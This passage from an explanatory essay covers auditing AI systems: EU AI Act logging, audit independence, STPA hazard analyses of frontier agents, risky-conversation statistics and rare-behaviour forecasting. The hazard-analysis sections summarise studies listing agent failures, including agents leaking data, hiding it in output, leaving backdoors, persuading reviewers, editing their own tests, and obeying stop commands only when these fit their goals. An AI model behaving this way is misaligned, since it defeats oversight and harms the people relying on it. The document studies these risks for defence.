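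The start dates for Articles 72 and 73 are uncertain. The amendment postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and the European Commission lists post-market monitoring under Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, therefore treats both articles as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor until those rules apply.

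*Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, such as live facial recognition. Their logs must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. An auditor could use these records to count matches and find out who checked them. The records would not show how many innocent people the police stopped, so a police force would have to record that itself. *Recital 155*, on the European Commission's website, excludes sensitive operational data held by law enforcement from post-market monitoring, so providers may be unable to learn what happened after a match.

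For other systems, an ordinary log may miss the most important failures. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that developers usually record inputs, outputs and model versions, while many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation or oversight. At the invented agency, such a log would record that the model scored a claim at 0.83 and the agency suspended the claim, but not that the clerk assumed a supervisor would read the payslip.

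The EU's AI Office has powers that resemble the five tests. For the systems it supervises directly, it may enter business premises, copy records, question staff, demand access to the systems and appoint independent auditors. It can also fine companies that obstruct it. Most stand-alone high-risk systems will face much less outside scrutiny before they reach the market. The provider of a benefits model, for example, may assess its own compliance with the Act.

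### When an audit changes what people do

An agency could fill in all seven links without protecting anyone. Kroll and colleagues borrow a phrase from Michael Power, who studied the spread of auditing, and warn that documentation can turn into "expensive but meaningless rituals". They call the result *symbolic compliance*. Some employers, for instance, have satisfied the rules on sexual harassment with the bare minimum of procedures, which did not necessarily reduce harassment. If the agency's clerks learn that auditors check whether they opened the payroll record, they may open it for two seconds and close it, which would make the log look better without helping them catch more mistakes.

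Organisations can also fail to act when a review finds real problems, as happened after the Bhopal audit and the tribunal rulings on Robodebt. Appointing an internal critic may not help either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an official devil's advocate had little effect when others saw the dissent as part of a procedure.

Better evidence that audits can work comes from other fields. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. When the government told randomly chosen villages that their chance of being audited had risen from about 4% to 100%, unexplained spending there fell by about eight percentage points. But some officials in those villages shifted to misconduct that an audit of spending was less likely to expose, giving more of the jobs to their relatives.

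Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell which mattered most. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than benefits decisions. Even so, the result is a reason for concern about any arrangement in which companies hire their own auditors, as they are expected to do under the White House commitments.

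Barrett and colleagues show that outsiders can find important gaps in an AI developer's safety case in a few months, but they don't show that the developer then changed its practice. Kroll and colleagues say that the benefits of AI documentation still need to be tested empirically. They expect records to help when staff use them to make decisions, and critics to help when they are independent, have access to information, are protected from retaliation and can influence the outcome. They also argue that an organisation should agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, so that nobody has to argue for their importance each time.

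The invented agency can build these conditions into its audits. The national audit office, rather than the agency, would choose the auditor and pay the fee, and a second team would recheck one file in 20. The auditor would choose some tests only after arriving, so that mistakes would be harder to hide. If clerks caught fewer than 60% of the errors the auditor had planted, the agency would have to stop suspending claims until the clerks passed a new test. A minister could overrule this, but would have to publish the reason and the number of families likely to lose money as a result. Three months later, the auditor would return without notice and draw a new sample.

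## Apply the method to general-purpose models and agents

An auditor who returns to the invented benefits agency after three months can repeat the earlier tests because the agency's model still does the same job. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no fixed job. Suppose the agency licenses one to draft letters. Within a month, clerks are also using it to summarise claim files, and claimants are asking it whether they qualify for help.

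### A model with no fixed use

If a summary leaves out a payslip, a clerk may suspend a correct claim. The agency already lists that hazardous state, and the payment ledger will still record it. But if a mother asks the model whether she qualifies and wrongly gets the answer "no", she may never apply, and her case won't appear in the ledger. The agency needs to add a hazardous state, "the agency tells an entitled person that she is not entitled", and a new way to count it, such as checking a random sample of conversations each week.

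The developer and the agency also each hold only some of the controls. The developer trains the model, decides which requests it should refuse and can change it overnight. The agency decides which files the model can open and whether it can stop a payment. If someone misses rent after a conversation with the model, the developer may see only the conversation, and the agency may see the missed rent without knowing that an update had changed the model's answers. A contract can help by requiring the developer to announce updates and keep the old version running while the agency tests the new one.

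Some technology workers interviewed by Rismani and colleagues asked how hazard analysis could work for a model with no defined use. An organisation can analyse each use separately, since nobody can list the hazardous states of every possible use. It should reopen the analysis whenever the model gets a new task, tool or group of users. This is especially important for an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, because it can do damage before anyone reads its work.

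### Three hazard analyses of advanced AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company, which does not know whether it can trust the agent. Mylius drew the system boundary around the company and listed six losses, then focused on the loss of confidential research. The paper prints four of its 18 hazardous states, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company, opens an unauthorised communication channel, hides data in harmless-looking output, or leaves a hidden way into the company's systems.

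Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this scenario. STPA drew attention to further causes that such a case should address, many of them human or organisational. For example, security staff may detect a leak but lack the authority to stop the agent when research managers want to finish a project, or the agent may persuade the person who checks its work. The sketch was not meant to be complete, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes, so the comparison does not show that STPA is the best method. However, STPA need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented.

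*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025) models a more general case, in which a person controls any process that contains AI, so it offers a table of possible causes of loss of control instead of a list of hazardous states. One cause is an AI that obeys a stop command only when stopping does not interfere with its own goals. Another is a controller who processes information much more slowly than the AI, which makes badly timed commands hard to avoid. The table does not cover systems with several agents or AI that modifies its own training. The study also suggests that modelling could show designers that a planned system is uncontrollable and should not be built.

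The most detailed list comes from Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They used public documents to model a coding agent inside a typical leading AI company. The table gives their eight hazardous states. The right-hand column is an illustration and does not come from their paper.

| Hazardous state | What the company could count |
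|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task needs | Unneeded permissions in a random sample of tasks |
| Staff adopt its work without an effective independent check | Seeded faults that reach the company's code |
| Only software filters the monitoring data before it reaches a person | Decisions made without access to the original data |
| Safeguards do not match the model's abilities | Days a new model runs before staff retest the safeguards |
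| The task goes beyond what the company has validated | Tasks outside the validated range |
| The agent works faster than people can detect and stop a problem | Two times, explained below |
| The model influences the tests used to judge it | Tests that it wrote or edited |
| The company cannot safely undo its work or shut it down | Failed shutdown drills |

Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two other methods, including one for checking whether published plans assign every control to somebody. The plans named nobody for four controls, including the power to pause or restrict a model. They named somebody who could allow a model's early use inside the company, but nobody who could later reduce that use.

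The other method is to look for ways that ordinary work can weaken a safeguard. For example, reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and may check whether the code does what the explanation describes without asking whether it should. Tests of the model alone would miss both problems. However, a company may have assigned a control without saying so publicly, and the researchers had no operating data to confirm that reviewers behave this way. None of the three studies measured how often any hazardous state occurs.

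### When an agent works faster than people can respond

An organisation can make the sixth state in the table countable by measuring two times, both from the agent's first harmful action:

time to harm = time until the damage becomes impossible to undo

time to stop = time to detect the problem + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect.

The system is in the hazardous state whenever the time to stop is longer than the time to harm.

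In the scenario that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, human review comes about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. If an agent went wrong one minute into an eight-hour task, a reviewer would first look at it nearly eight and a half hours later. An agent acting every ten seconds would take about 2,870 actions between going wrong and finishing the task. Even a 30-minute delay can be too long. At its average rate, Knight Capital's faulty trading code would have sent about 2.7 million orders in that time.

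The time to harm depends on the action. If the invented agency lets an agent suspend claims, a mistaken suspension does little damage until the next payment is due, so a half-hour delay in catching it would usually be acceptable. If the same agent emails a claimant's medical records to a stranger, the time to harm is a few seconds. The agency should therefore hold outgoing emails until somebody has checked them. Carlucci and colleagues recommend holding back an agent's output or slowing it down whenever oversight cannot keep up. Either measure reduces the speed that makes agents attractive.

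The agency can measure the time to stop by planting harmless test events at random hours. It should report the slowest responses as well as the average. If nine drills take ten minutes each and a tenth, at night, takes six hours, the average is only 45 minutes. The agency should start timing at the event rather than the alert, so that the result includes the time before anyone noticed.

### How often risky conversations occur

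Developers have begun to publish rates of conversations that could harm the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show certain signs in a given week. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and gives the numbers of people below.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
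|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people with these symptoms use it just as others do.

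These figures measure exposure. The company enters a hazardous state when ChatGPT gives a harmful response to somebody in danger, and OpenAI does not publish how often that happens. It reports that inadequate responses about suicide and self-harm fell by an estimated 65%, but not how many remain. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on these subjects, the updated model met the company's standards 91% of the time. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so applying the 9% failure rate to 1.2 million people would probably give far too high an estimate of how many receive an inadequate response each week (about 108,000).

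The shares are uncertain. OpenAI gives no margin of error and warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results. It accepts some false positives to find more real cases. If its detector wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users for psychosis or mania, those mistakes would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000 people. Clinicians also disagreed about what a good response is, agreeing 71% to 77% of the time when they rated the same responses.

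Anthropic, which makes Claude, took part in a study with a more fully documented method. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could lead people to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a severe case, the chatbot might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot.

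| | Share of conversations | Per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Evidence that such a distortion occurred | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Evidence that a user acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 300,000 |

The researchers use 100 million conversations a day to illustrate the scale of a large chatbot. The first row resembles a hazardous state, while the second and third are closer to a loss. The second row also includes conversations with only moderate potential, so dividing it by the first would not give the share of severe cases that ended in harm.

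With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is small. The 95% interval for the first row runs from about 0.072% to 0.081%. Errors by the models matter more. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that measure counts a moderate conversation rated "severe" as agreement, so it gives little assurance about the severe rate. The screening also lost slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations. In addition, people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it.

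The rate varies widely between uses. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if nothing improved for people seeking relationship advice. Sharma and colleagues also found that users rated the risky conversations more highly than usual, so a company cannot rely on satisfaction scores to find them.

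The two companies' figures do not show which chatbot is safer. OpenAI counts users over a week, Anthropic's study counts conversations, and each looks for different things.

### California's count of crisis referrals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting on 1 July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The state will post the data online. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not those used only for customer service.

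This number measures how often a safeguard acted, not how often it was needed. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts, and one refers 9,000 of them for help while the other refers 3,000. The more careful operator will report three times as many referrals, and a reader could easily conclude that its chatbot is more dangerous. The law also limits the report to the listed items, which do not include the number of users, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the report alone.

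An earlier draft of SB 243 would have been more useful because it required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025). The second count comes close to counting a hazardous state. The draft also required regular independent audits, which trade groups opposed as costly for general-purpose models. The final law drops both counts and the audits. It requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that it gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Operators could fill the gap by publishing their user numbers separately, along with the share of test conversations in which their chatbot failed to offer help.

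### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Some behaviour, such as giving somebody instructions for making a weapon, is dangerous even if it happens only a few times. If a developer tests 1,000 requests and sees no such answer, the rule of three excludes only rates above 0.3%, so a billion requests could still produce up to three million dangerous answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that fails 100 times may succeed on the next attempt. They call the chance of success its *elicitation probability*, *p*. Their method has four steps:

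1. Estimate *p* for each request in the test, either by repeating the request many times or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of the number of requests.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

As a simplified example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests works once in 10,000 attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 requests works once in 1,000 attempts. Extending a line through those two points gives the forecasts below.

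| Number of requests | Chance that the most dangerous one works |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% |

Small chances also accumulate across requests. The probability of at least one dangerous answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

A million requests, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would produce at least one dangerous answer about 63% of the time.

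Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were within that range. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more serious error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

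With a tenfold error, the forecast is too imprecise for deciding how many reviewers to hire, but a developer can still use it to anticipate a problem that no test has yet produced. Experiments have not shown that it works at the scale of a popular chatbot, because they covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, and going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests is a millionfold increase. The experiments were also based on the assumption that users would send the same kinds of request as the testers. But attackers change their approach when one fails, so a developer should repeat the forecast with recent requests after release.

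### Safeguard thresholds in developers' frameworks

Many leading AI companies publish a *frontier safety framework*, a policy for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. A good framework pairs two thresholds. One is an ability that would make the model dangerous, and the other is how well the safeguards must work once the model has it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as keeping the success rate of bypass attempts below 1%. None scored above 50% for explaining why its pairs of thresholds would keep the remaining risk acceptable.

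These scores apply to written promises, so a company with good private practices could score badly. The evaluators work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework that came third. Anthropic, which came first, replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment. Carlucci and colleagues, whose sources included the new version, still found no one named in the public record as having the power to pause a model. They did not score the new version, so their finding does not show whether its safeguard targets are more measurable.

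Vague targets are also hard to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

A measurable target would make this clearer. Suppose a developer promises that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass its safeguards will succeed. If outside testers made 300 varied attempts and all failed, the rule of three would support the promise. If eight succeeded, the promise would probably be false, because a true rate of 1% would produce eight or more successes in only about one in 80 such tests. The developer would still have to justify the target, since 10,000 of every million real attempts would succeed at a 1% rate. The framework should therefore state how many attempts the developer expects and how much harm one success could do, and name the person who must withdraw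 the model if it fails the test.
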